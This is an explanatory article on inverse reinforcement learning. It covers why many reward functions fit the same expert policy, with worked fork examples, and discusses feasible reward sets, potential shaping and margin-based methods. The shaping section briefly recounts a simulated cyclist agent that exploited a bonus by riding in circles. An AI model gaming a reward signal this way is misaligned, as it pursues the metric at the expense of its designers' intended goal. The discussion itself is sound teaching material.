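# Why inverse reinforcement learning cannot identify a unique reward, and how likelihood-based methods use the behaviour an expert did not show

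## Rewards, policies and the problem of inferring one from the other

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding a reward function that would account for an agent's behaviour. The agent may be a driver, an animal, a helicopter pilot or a computer program. The reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each situation it can be in. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer writes down the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

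Much of the interest in the inverse problem arises because rewards are hard to write by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. A reward for driving would need a weight for each of these. Both researchers could drive competently, but neither felt able to specify the weights with confidence, and showing someone how to drive is much easier. Inverse reinforcement learning has also been used at scale. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, in Google Maps, which used 110 million trips to estimate a route-preference function with 360 million parameters. The resulting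 recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24 per cent.

### Markov decision processes

Most work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R defines the rewards, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

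*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of an office robot that collects empty drink cans. The robot's state is its battery level, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery may run flat and someone has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. The chapter treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

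The same chapter states the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. IRL assumes that such a signal underlies the expert's behaviour, so it looks for one number per state, or per state and action.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that an agent starting there can expect to collect:

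Vπ(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and actions chosen by π.

The Q-value isolates a single choice. It is the expected discounted reward from taking action a now, whatever the policy prescribes, and following the policy from the next step on:

Qπ(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′), summing over the possible next states s′.

Here the reward depends only on the state. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) uses the same convention, which comes from the early literature. Other papers let the reward also depend on the action or the next state.

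An optimal policy has, in every state, a value at least as high as that of any other policy. Comparing a policy with all its rivals one by one would be hopeless, since their number grows exponentially with the number of states. The Bellman condition, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, replaces the comparison with a local check. A deterministic policy π is optimal exactly when

Qπ(s, π(s)) ≥ Qπ(s, a) for every state s and every action a.

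In words, deviating from the policy once and then returning to it never increases the expected discounted reward. It follows that longer deviations don't either. In any finite series of deviations, the condition implies that undoing the last one does not reduce the expected reward. The same is then true of the one before it, and so on back to the first. Deviating forever cannot do better, because discounting shrinks the contribution of the distant future towards zero.

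The optimal values themselves satisfy Bellman's equation,

V\*(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′).

For γ below 1, this equation has exactly one solution. An algorithm can find it by repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess, since each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Rawat and Rust add that, barring ties, a single action attains the maximum in each state. In the forward problem, a reward therefore determines the values, and the values almost always determine the optimal policy.

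### A fork with two roads

An agent is at a fork, the state s0. Going left always leads to a state with reward x per step, and going right always leads to a state with reward y per step. Both states are absorbing, meaning that once the agent arrives, it stays there whatever it does. The agent receives a reward of r0 for the one step it spends at the fork, and the discount factor is 0.9.

The Q-values follow by working backwards. An agent in the left-hand state collects x now, 0.9x at the next step, 0.81x at the one after, and so on, a geometric series that sums to x / (1 − 0.9) = 10x. Going left from the fork therefore yields r0 at once and 10x after one step of delay:

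Q(left) = r0 + 0.9 × 10x = r0 + 9x

and by the same steps

Q(right) = r0 + 0.9 × 10y = r0 + 9y.

These Q-values need no superscript for the policy, because nothing the agent does after the fork affects the reward it receives. If r0 is 1, x is 2 and y is 3, then going left is worth 19 and going right is worth 28, so the optimal policy is to go right. The factor of 9 and the r0 term both depend on the convention that an agent collects the reward of the state it is leaving. If the agent instead collected the reward of the state it enters, the two Q-values would be 10x and 10y.

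In the inverse version of the example, an observer who does not know r0, x or y watches an expert reach the fork and go right.

### The inverse problem

Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Vroman (2014) sets out the formulation in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The inputs are measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, measurements of what it sensed, and a model of the environment. The output is an estimate of the reward function the agent is trying to optimise. Russell also sketched a way to compute this estimate by writing the probability of the observed behaviour as a function of the reward's parameters and adjusting the parameters to raise that probability.

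Two years later, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), using linear programming rather than this likelihood sketch. They set the problem in an MDP, where the agent's sensory input is the current state, and sought a reward function given observed, optimal behaviour. Such a function could help an agent acquire a skill from someone who has it, or show what a natural system, such as a foraging animal, is optimising. Two of their three algorithms require the expert's whole policy, including what the expert would do in states it never enters. One of these handles a finite list of states, with a separate reward for each. The other handles very large or infinite state spaces by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state such as a car's speed or lane. The third algorithm uses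 only a finite set of trajectories, each a record of the states an expert passed through and the actions it took. Ng and Russell called this case the more realistic one.

Later writers kept this formulation. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as one in which a learner is given an MDP without its reward, along with either the expert's policy or a set of perfectly observed trajectories, and must determine the reward that best explains the expert's behaviour. In the classical problem, the learner knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but not the reward R. In the fork example, the learner knows where both roads lead, that neither has a way back, and that γ is 0.9.

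A learner that has to estimate the transition probabilities from data may find a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal in the estimated environment but not in the real one. With n states and k actions, Komanduru and Honorio's method needs on the order of n² log(nk) samples to avoid this, provided that some reward makes the expert's action better than every alternative in every state by a fixed margin. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of that margin, so near-ties require many samples and an exact tie would require infinitely many.

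The learner must also assume a link between the reward and the expert's actions, because the environment does not supply one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls this link the model of behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed the expert was optimal. Other work allows an expert who falls short of the optimum by a bounded amount, or one who chooses better actions with higher probability, as in the Boltzmann policy that Vroman uses. The same trip to the right can support different conclusions under different models of behaviour.

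Even given all of this, the inverse problem is not as well behaved as the forward one, because many rewards fit the same policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell (1998) with recognising that this difficulty remains even when the learner has perfect information about optimal behaviour.

### Recovering the reward and reproducing the behaviour

Vroman distinguishes IRL from apprenticeship learning. The goal of IRL is to find a stand-in for the expert's reward function, while the goal of apprenticeship learning is to find a policy that performs well under the expert's actual reward function.

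Apprenticeship learning can succeed even when the learner fails to recover the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may never find this reward, but its policy will still perform nearly as well as the expert under it. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Two policies that accumulate the same discounted total of every feature then earn the same value whatever the weights are, so a learner who matches the expert's totals doesn't need to know the weights. At the fork, a learner who copies the expert and goes right does exactly as well as the expert without knowing x, y or r0.

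How to score a method therefore depends on the aim. Arora and Doshi consider measuring the distance between the learned reward and the true one, but object that two rewards can differ greatly in their numbers and lead to the same behaviour, or nearly agree and lead to very different behaviour. Counting the states in which the learned policy departs from the expert's can also mislead, since one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the whole task. They settle on the loss in value, which is the value of the expert's policy minus that of the learner's, both evaluated under the true reward. In the numerical version of the fork, a learner who goes left has a loss of 28 − 19 = 9 at s0. This measure requires the true reward, so it works only in tests where the experimenter chose the reward. Because it compares only policies, it measures success at apprenticeship, and a learner with a badly wrong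 reward and a good policy gets a perfect score. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids mixing the two aims by treating separately the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions of trajectories and the error in the reward's parameters.

For a long time the field mostly pursued the easier aim of imitation. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes that the best-known methods of the preceding years tried to mimic optimal behaviour in the environments presented to them and did not try to generalise to new tasks.

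Inferring a reward is useful when circumstances change. A policy records what to do in the circumstances where the expert acted, and those actions may be wrong in new ones. With a reward and a model of the new circumstances, we can predict what the expert would do there by planning.

Suppose someone swaps the two roads, so that going left now leads to the state with reward y. If x is 2 and y is 3, a learner who copied the rule "go right" gets a return of 19 when 28 is possible. A learner who knows the three rewards recomputes the Q-values and goes left. Arora and Doshi trace the general claim that rewards transfer better than policies to Russell's 1998 paper. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of IRL as recovering rewards that carry over to environments with different dynamics.

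Economists want to know people's preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past data cannot show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated consumers' preferences from their choices under the existing tax and computed what the same consumers would do under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol leaves most Danes better off, raises more revenue from cars and reduces carbon dioxide emissions.

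*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that complicates the argument. It uses RecSim, a simulated recommender system, and removes more and more of the genre that each simulated task prefers, which pushes behaviour into states that the original data rarely reached. Behaviour cloning, which copies actions without inferring a reward, was competitive when the environment was unchanged, but its results deteriorated as the change grew. The return of LowRank, a multi-task IRL method, showed no significant trend as behaviour moved into unfamiliar states. However, IQ-Learn and GenPQR, two rival methods for the inverse problem, lost about 17 percentage points of return for every additional tenth of behaviour that fell outside the original data. RecSim favours a clear contrast. In two other environments, a grid of rooms and a simulated highway, ordinary trajectories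 already exposed the features that mattered, and plausible changes produced no comparably clean shift. But IQ-Learn had matched the leading methods in RecSim before the environment changed, so a good fit to the expert's behaviour in the original environment did not guarantee good decisions in a changed one.

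## The set of rewards that make a policy optimal

The set of rewards that make a given policy optimal can be described exactly. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by describing this set, which later work calls the feasible reward set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as the entire set of objectives that the expert may be optimising. An observer who knows the environment and the expert's policy, and assumes only that the expert is optimal, can conclude that the true reward is in this set but cannot tell which reward it is.

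### Ng and Russell's condition

Suppose there are n states and k actions, and the reward depends only on the state, so that R is a list of n numbers. To simplify the notation, we relabel the actions in each state so that the expert's action is always a₁. For each action a, let Pₐ be the n × n matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the transition probability T(s′ | s, a). P₁ is the matrix for the expert's action. Each row sums to one.

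Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, starts the proof from the Bellman condition, under which the Q-value of a₁ is at least that of any other action. Both Q-values contain the same R(s), because the agent collects it whatever it does, and both multiply the value of the next state by γ. Cancelling these leaves a comparison between next states:

(P₁ − Pₐ)V ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁.

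Here V lists the value of each state under the expert's policy, and the inequality must hold in every state separately. The values themselves depend on the reward through V = R + γP₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁.

Each step also works in reverse, so a reward makes the policy optimal exactly when it satisfies these n(k − 1) inequalities.

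The inverse matrix equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, so its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. P₁ − Pₐ is the difference in next-state probabilities between following the expert and deviating once to action a. The product of the two matrices gives the extra discounted visits to each state from following the expert, with negative entries for states visited less. Multiplying by R gives the total reward from these changes in visits, which must not be negative.

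At the fork, the expert's action is to go right. Only the row for s0 matters, because in the two end states both actions lead to the same place. With the states in the order s0, left, right, that row of P₁ − Pₐ is (0, −1, 1). An agent that starts in either end state stays there, which counts as 10 discounted visits. The product is therefore (0, −10, 10), and the condition is 10y − 10x ≥ 0, or simply y ≥ x. (The two Q-values differed by 9(y − x). The remaining factor of 0.9 is the γ that cancelled in the derivation.)

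The reward r0 does not affect which choice is optimal, because the agent spends exactly one step at the fork either way. If each candidate reward is a point (r0, x, y) in three-dimensional space, the plane x = y divides the space in half, and the expert's choice rules out the half where x > y. The rewards (1, 2, 3), (−50, 0, 0.001) and (4, 4, 4) all remain possible.

Watching the expert go right a second time yields the same inequality, so more trips do not narrow the set. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for rewards built from weighted features. How far the reward could be identified depended on the layout of the environment, which fixes how trajectories can differ in their features, and not on the amount of feedback.

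### Rewards that also depend on the action

Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the corresponding condition for a reward R(s, a), which is a list of nk numbers:

[I − (Iᴬ − γT)(I − γTπ)⁻¹Eπ]R ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is easiest to read from right to left. Eπ picks out the reward of the expert's own action in each state, and (I − γTπ)⁻¹ turns these rewards into the values V of the expert's policy. Iᴬ copies V once for each action, while γT gives the expected discounted value after each action. The left-hand side therefore equals Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s) for every state and action. This difference is the action's advantage, which is what the agent gains by taking the action once and then returning to the policy. A reward makes the policy optimal exactly when no action has a positive advantage.

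Letting the reward depend on the action can greatly enlarge the set of rewards that make a policy optimal. Suppose an agent can stay or switch in each of two states, and always stays. If rewards depend only on the state, staying in the first state is optimal only if its value is at least that of the second, and staying in the second requires the reverse. The two states must therefore have the same reward. If rewards can also depend on the action, a bonus for staying explains the behaviour too.

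The inequalities provide a test for any proposed reward. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, with an explicit form that generates the whole set instead. For each state, choose any number V(s). For each state and action, choose a number A(s, a) that is zero if the expert takes the action and zero or negative otherwise. Then set

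R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + A(s, a).

A reward fits exactly when it has this form, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* also notes. For the expert's action, A is zero, so the formula reduces to the Bellman equation for the expert's policy, with V as its solution. Every other action has advantage A(s, a), which is never positive, so the expert's policy is optimal. Conversely, any reward that fits can be written in this form using its own V and A.

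V has n free values and A has n(k − 1), which add up to nk, the number of entries in R. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, complete knowledge of an optimal policy fixes none of these 400 values and restricts only the signs of the 300 that belong to A.

### A convex cone

The inequalities are all linear in R and have zero on the right-hand side, so if two rewards satisfy them, their sum and any positive multiple of either reward do too. The set of rewards that satisfy the inequalities is therefore a convex cone. In particular, the average of two such rewards also satisfies them.

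The zero reward is in the cone because it makes both sides of every inequality zero. Every constant reward is in the cone too. If every step gives a reward of c, every state has value c/(1 − γ), so no action leads to a better state than another. These rewards are degenerate, meaning that they make every policy optimal. Komanduru and Honorio sort IRL problems into three regimes, one of which consists of policies that no nonzero reward makes optimal. That regime is empty, because every policy is optimal under a nonzero constant reward.

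*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) arrives at the same cone by comparing whole policies. A policy's occupancy measure lists the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. A reward fits when no achievable occupancy measure gives a higher value than the expert's, and the set of such rewards is called the normal cone at the expert's occupancy measure. To fix the scale, the paper considers only rewards that are non-negative and sum to one. This normalisation still allows the degenerate reward that gives the same value to every action in every state.

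### Changes that leave the expert optimal

Suppose the true reward at the fork is (1, 2, 3), which makes going left worth 19 and going right worth 28.

Adding 10 to every reward gives (11, 12, 13) and raises both Q-values by 100, to 119 and 128, so their order is unchanged. This relies on the agent collecting rewards for the same length of time whatever it does. If the left-hand road ended the task, a large enough constant would make going right attractive merely because the agent would keep collecting rewards.

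Multiplying every reward by 10 gives Q-values of 190 and 280, and the agent still goes right. An optimal expert's choices therefore show which road is better, but not by how much.

Potential shaping, a less obvious transformation, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where the potential Φ is a function that assigns a number to every state. The idea comes from attempts to help learning algorithms with extra rewards. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every step gives a reward of −1, and every step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then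 give a total reward of 1, which the agent can collect indefinitely.

With a potential, the step back forfeits whatever bonus the step forward earned. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … the added rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with the third, and so on, leaving γᵐΦ(s_m) − Φ(s₀) after m steps. Φ is bounded because there are finitely many states, so discounting shrinks the first term to zero as m grows, and the sum tends to −Φ(s₀). The returns of all trajectories from the same starting state therefore change by the same amount. Each Q-value and state value falls by Φ(s), so the advantages don't change. As Klassen points out, this holds for any policy, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

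In the fork example, let the potential be 10 in the left-hand state and zero elsewhere. Entering that state now gives an extra reward of 9, but each step spent there gives 1 less reward than before. The discounted total of these deductions is 9, which cancels the extra reward, so going left is still worth 19.

A constant shift is a case of shaping with the same potential in every state. Another case uses the optimal values as the potential. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes that credits Porteus (1975) with an early version of the result, observes that the new value function is then zero everywhere. At the fork, the potentials are 28 for s0, 20 for the left-hand state and 30 for the right-hand state, and the shaped reward is −9 for turning left and zero for everything else. An agent that likes what lies to the right therefore behaves the same way here as an agent that only dislikes turning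 left.

Lowering the reward of an action that the expert already rejects, by any amount, also keeps the expert's policy optimal. The policy never collects that reward, so its value is unchanged, while the rejected action becomes even worse. Unlike shaping and scaling, this can change how the rejected actions compare with one another. If three roads lead to end states worth x = 2, y = 3 and z = 1 per step, an expert takes the road to y, and the roads to x and z have advantages of −9 and −18. Shaping would leave both advantages unchanged, and scaling would multiply both by the same factor. Lowering x to 0 changes the first advantage to −27 and leaves the second at −18, so the road to x goes from second best to worst.

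Metelli and colleagues' explicit form combines these changes. The terms in V come from shaping the zero reward with potential −V, and the terms in A lower the rewards of actions the expert did not take. Shaping the zero reward and then penalising those actions can therefore produce every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal.

If the reward can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, it can be changed in one more way without affecting which policies are optimal. When an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, adding 5 to the reward for arriving at one and subtracting 5 from the reward for arriving at the other leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this S′-redistribution.

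### What is safe in every environment

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number preserve optimal policies. Conversely, they proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, any other transformation may lead to suboptimal policies.

Even with an optimal expert, IRL does not generally determine the reward up to shaping and scale. The theorem covers only changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policy whatever the transition probabilities are. An observer doing IRL usually knows the transition probabilities, so a candidate reward only has to make the expert's policy optimal under those, and more rewards meet that weaker condition.

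In the three-road example, lowering the reward for x from 2 to 0 doesn't change the optimal choice as long as the road to y is open. Now suppose a diversion sends anyone who takes that road to z instead. Under the original reward, the agent should choose x (reward 2) over z (reward 1). Under the altered reward, it should choose z. Both rewards fit the expert's behaviour perfectly in the first environment, but they make different choices optimal in the second.

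A change to the reward can match shaping in one environment but not in another. Raising r0 from 1 to 6 at the original fork has the same effect as a potential of −5 there and zero elsewhere, since each adds 5 to the one step the agent spends there. If the agent could also wait at the fork, the potential would add only 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5 to each step of waiting, while the higher state reward would still add 5. With y = 3, the agent would then wait forever if r0 were 6 but go right if r0 were 1.

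Skalse and colleagues characterise the larger class for a fixed environment. A new reward preserves the optimal actions if, for some function Ψ of the state, the expected reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state never exceeds Ψ(s), and equals it only for the actions that were optimal before. Ψ is the new value function. They prove that a policy which gives some probability to every optimal action determines the reward up to this class of changes, and no further. The class includes all potential shaping, as well as lowering x. In the environment with 100 states and 4 actions, shaping and scaling can change a reward R(s, a) in at most 101 independent directions, compared with 400 for the feasible set.

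### The objection to the constant-reward example

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) argues that rewards can sometimes be identified, although many papers suggest otherwise by calling IRL ill-posed and giving the example of a constant reward, which is compatible with any optimal behaviour. The example does not hold in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the agent earns a bonus for acting unpredictably as well as its ordinary reward. A constant reward then makes random behaviour the only optimum, so it cannot explain an expert who always goes right.

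The example of constant rewards proves little by itself. These rewards form a single line in a space that may have hundreds of dimensions, and an observer could rule them out by assumption. If they were the only problem, ambiguity would be a minor obstacle for IRL.

Constant rewards are not the only problem, however, for the experts that Ng and Russell had in mind. Kim and colleagues restrict their analysis to objectives that always have a unique optimal policy, and they acknowledge that the standard objective, expected discounted reward, is not one of them. Under that objective, removing every constant reward from the fork still leaves half of the space. The freedom to shape rewards and penalise rejected actions does not depend on constants.

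The paper that raises this objection also gives an example of severe ambiguity under maximum entropy. The next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does. One reward function gives 10 more in a particular state than anywhere else, and another gives the same reward everywhere. The agent behaves identically under both because it has no influence over where it goes. The objection therefore succeeds against the constant-reward illustration and shows that the model of behaviour matters, but it does not show that ambiguity is rare. Experts with a Boltzmann policy reveal more about the reward than optimal experts do, but still not all of it.

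### Demanding a unique optimum

The Bellman condition requires the expert's action to be worth at least as much as any other, so it accepts ties. That is the only reason constant rewards fit an expert who goes right. A policy is weakly optimal if no other policy does better, and uniquely optimal if every other policy does worse. To require unique optimality, an observer requires the expert's action to be worth more than any other. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states that the expert's policy is the only optimal one if every action the expert never takes has a strictly negative advantage.

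If we ignore the end states, where the two actions are the same, the condition at the fork becomes y > x. This excludes the zero reward, every other constant reward, and other ties such as (7, 2, 2). A planner given (4, 4, 4) could go either way, and going left loses 9 under the true reward. With any reward where y > x, it will go right, as the expert did.

The stricter requirement does very little to identify the expert's reward, though. It removes only the plane x = y from the half-space, and a plane has no volume. Rewards arbitrarily close to constant, such as (4, 4, 4.0001), remain. The same is true in larger environments. There are finitely many strict inequalities, and a reward that satisfies them all satisfies each by some margin. Small enough changes to its entries keep every inequality true, so a ball of rewards around it also satisfies them. Komanduru and Honorio likewise find infinitely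 many solutions whenever a strict one exists, even when they count all positive multiples of a reward as one.

They also observe that rescaling the reward can turn any positive gap between the expert's action and the next best into a gap of at least 1. The size of the gap is therefore meaningful only once the scale is fixed, so any rule that selects the reward with the largest gap must fix the scale first.

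Some policies cannot be uniquely optimal under any reward of the assumed kind. If rewards depend only on the state, one example is the policy of the agent that stays put in both of its states. An expert may also be indifferent between two actions but always take the same one out of habit. Skalse and colleagues rule out such habits by assuming that the expert takes every optimal action with some probability, so any action the expert never takes must be worse. They concede that this assumption may be demanding, but they consider errors from it mild when the aim is to compute an optimal policy. A learner who mistakes indifference for preference will avoid some equally good actions without adopting any worse ones.

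### Incomplete policies

All of this assumes that the observer knows what the expert would do in every state. *Reward Compatibility* notes that earlier definitions of the feasible set, including that of Metelli and colleagues, make the same assumption. But someone who watches an expert drive to work every day gets no direct evidence of what the expert would do in a town off the route.

Suppose that the right-hand road now takes one extra step to reach the end state with reward y. The left-hand road leads to a second fork, where the agent can choose between end states with rewards b and c. Both routes are equally long, and the extra step and the second fork have a reward of zero. The expert goes right and never reaches the second fork, so the observer learns only that y ≥ b and y ≥ c. If the observer also knew that the expert would choose b at the second fork, the condition would be y ≥ b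 ≥ c. If the three rewards are different, the observed trip is consistent with two of their six possible orders, and the full policy with only one.

The extra freedom is much greater when the reward can depend on the action. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards in unvisited states can then take effectively any value, though the rewards for leaving the visited states may have to compensate. For example, if y is 3, the unvisited end state could have b = 1,000, as long as turning left at the first fork incurs a one-off penalty of at least 8.1 × 997, or about 8,076.

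The observer may also miss part of the expert's own path, for instance because a recording stops early. Suppose the left-hand road leads to a single end state with reward x, and the right-hand road leads to the second fork, whose end states have rewards b and c. The observer sees the expert turn right at the first fork and nothing after that. A reward then fits if either b or c is at least x, which is true for four of the six orders of x, b and c. If the observer also knew that the expert went on to the end state with reward b, only two orders would fit.

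This set is no longer convex. With x = 3, an expert who turns right may be heading for b, if b = 4 and c = 0, or for c, if b = 0 and c = 4. Averaging these two rewards gives b = c = 2, under which the expert should have turned left.

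## Choosing a reward by margin or by matching features

The inequalities that define the feasible set don't favour any reward in it, so an observer who needs a single reward has to use another criterion. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A wide margin gives a clear reason for the expert's choice, whereas the zero reward leaves it unexplained because every alternative is equally good.

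### Ng and Russell's linear program

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the proposal in full. In each state, take the gap between the expert's action and the next best one. The chosen reward maximises the sum of these gaps minus a penalty,

Σₛ minₐ [(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

where the minimum runs over the actions other than the expert's. The reward must also be in the feasible set, and every R(s) must lie between −Rmax and Rmax.

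This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Maximising the sum of gaps disfavours degenerate rewards, whose gaps are all zero. Without the bound Rmax, multiplying a reward by 1,000 would multiply its gaps by 1,000, so there would be no maximum. The last term, an L1 penalty, subtracts λ for each unit of reward, positive or negative, in any state. It removes reward that doesn't widen a gap. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, it also favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states, and a larger λ gives a simpler reward.

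At the fork, the only gap that can differ from zero is the one at s0, which is 10(y − x). The program therefore maximises

10(y − x) − λ(|r0| + |x| + |y|)

subject to y ≥ x and the bound. Changing r0 gains nothing and costs λ per unit, so r0 is zero. Raising y above zero gains 10 per unit and costs λ, and so does lowering x below zero. If λ is less than 10, both changes pay all the way to the bound, and the solution is (0, −Rmax, Rmax). If λ is more than 10, neither pays, and the solution is the zero reward.

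With a λ of 5, the inferred reward is (0, −1, 1) when Rmax is 1 and (0, −100, 100) when Rmax is 100. For a given Rmax, it would be the same whether the expert's true reward was (1, 2, 3) or (−50, 0, 0.001), because the expert's behaviour determines only which road gets the positive number.

The same thing happens in any environment, because doubling a reward doubles both its gaps and its penalty. If a reward scores above zero, scaling it up raises its score until one of its entries reaches the bound. If no feasible reward scores above zero, the zero reward is a solution. Zhu and colleagues derive the value of λ at which the zero reward becomes a solution, which is 10 at the fork. They recommend a λ just below this value to get the simplest nonzero reward, and they tell users to choose any positive number as the bound.

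The settings can affect which behaviour the reward favours, as well as the reward's size. Suppose the observer believes that rewards are never negative and replaces the bound with 0 ≤ R(s) ≤ 1. The solution is then (0, 0, 1), so the expert likes what lies to the right. If the observer instead believes that rewards are never positive, the solution is (0, −1, 0), so the expert only dislikes what lies to the left. For an agent that can also wait at the fork, the first reward makes going right the best choice, while the second makes waiting forever just as good as going right.

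With three roads, λ matters in the same way. If the expert takes the road to y rather than those to x and z, the gap is 10 times the difference between y and the larger of x and z. Lowering both x and z by 1 below zero widens the gap by 10 but adds 2λ to the penalty. The program therefore returns x = z = −Rmax when λ is 4, making the rejected roads bad, and x = z = 0 when λ is 6, making them neutral. It does not distinguish x from z in either case, although the true rewards in the earlier example were 2 and 1.

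The program can still recover a reward close to the true one. Zhu and colleagues ran it on a 16 × 16 grid, giving it the optimal policy for a known reward. The recovered and true rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85, on a measure that ignores scale and would be about 0 for a random guess. The optimal policies under the two rewards agreed in 94 per cent of states. The program's conditions make the expert's policy optimal under the recovered reward, so the disagreements are presumably ties between equally good actions. This is a good result, but it covers only one environment and one true reward.

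Komanduru and Honorio describe the wide gap and the sparse reward as choices Ng and Russell made to get a unique solution. Komanduru and Honorio's own version requires a gap of at least 1 for every rejected action in every state. Among the rewards that meet this requirement, it picks the one with the smallest L1 norm. The value 1 only fixes the scale, a point *Learning from Failures* (2025) makes about margins of this kind.

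They compared the two versions on small random environments with estimated transition probabilities. Given enough samples, their version almost always found a reward that made the expert's policy optimal in the true environment. Ng and Russell's program did this much less often, probably because it adds up the gaps, so it can leave a gap of zero in one state to get a wide one in another, and a small estimation error can turn the zero gap negative. But the newer version is no better at singling out a reward. At the fork, leaving aside the end states, it accepts (0, 0, 0.1), (0, −0.1, 0) and every reward on the line between them.

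### Margins that grow with the difference

To plan a route across open country, a robot needs a penalty for driving over grass, gravel or a steep slope. Engineers often set these penalties by hand and adjust them until the routes look right. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) instead learn them from example routes. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features and look for weights w that give the example route a higher reward than every other route.

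Requiring the same margin over every alternative would be odd, because a route that strays from the example by one cell is hardly a mistake. Ratliff and colleagues therefore define a loss, L, which measures how far a route departs from the example, for instance by counting the places it visits that the teacher did not. The required margin grows with the loss:

w · f(example) + ζ ≥ w · f(route) + L(route) for every possible route.

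Here f adds up the features along a route, and the slack variable ζ allows the example to fall short of the margin. The method finds the weights w that minimise ½‖w‖² plus a penalty on the slack.

The algorithm repeatedly plans the best route under the current weights plus a bonus for departing from the example. It then shifts the weights towards the features of the example and away from those of the planned route. If the example scores higher than other routes even when they receive the bonus, it should outscore them by more without it.

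In one test, Ratliff and colleagues drew a single training route on a satellite image. When the route followed a road, the planner followed roads in a region not used in training, and when the route kept to the trees, the planner did too. They also trained a classifier to predict each next step from local features in laser scans of terrain. It was typically right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, yet its complete routes matched the examples poorly. Planning whole routes evidently helps with imitation, which was their only aim. They describe their method as agnostic about whether a real reward function lies behind the behaviour.

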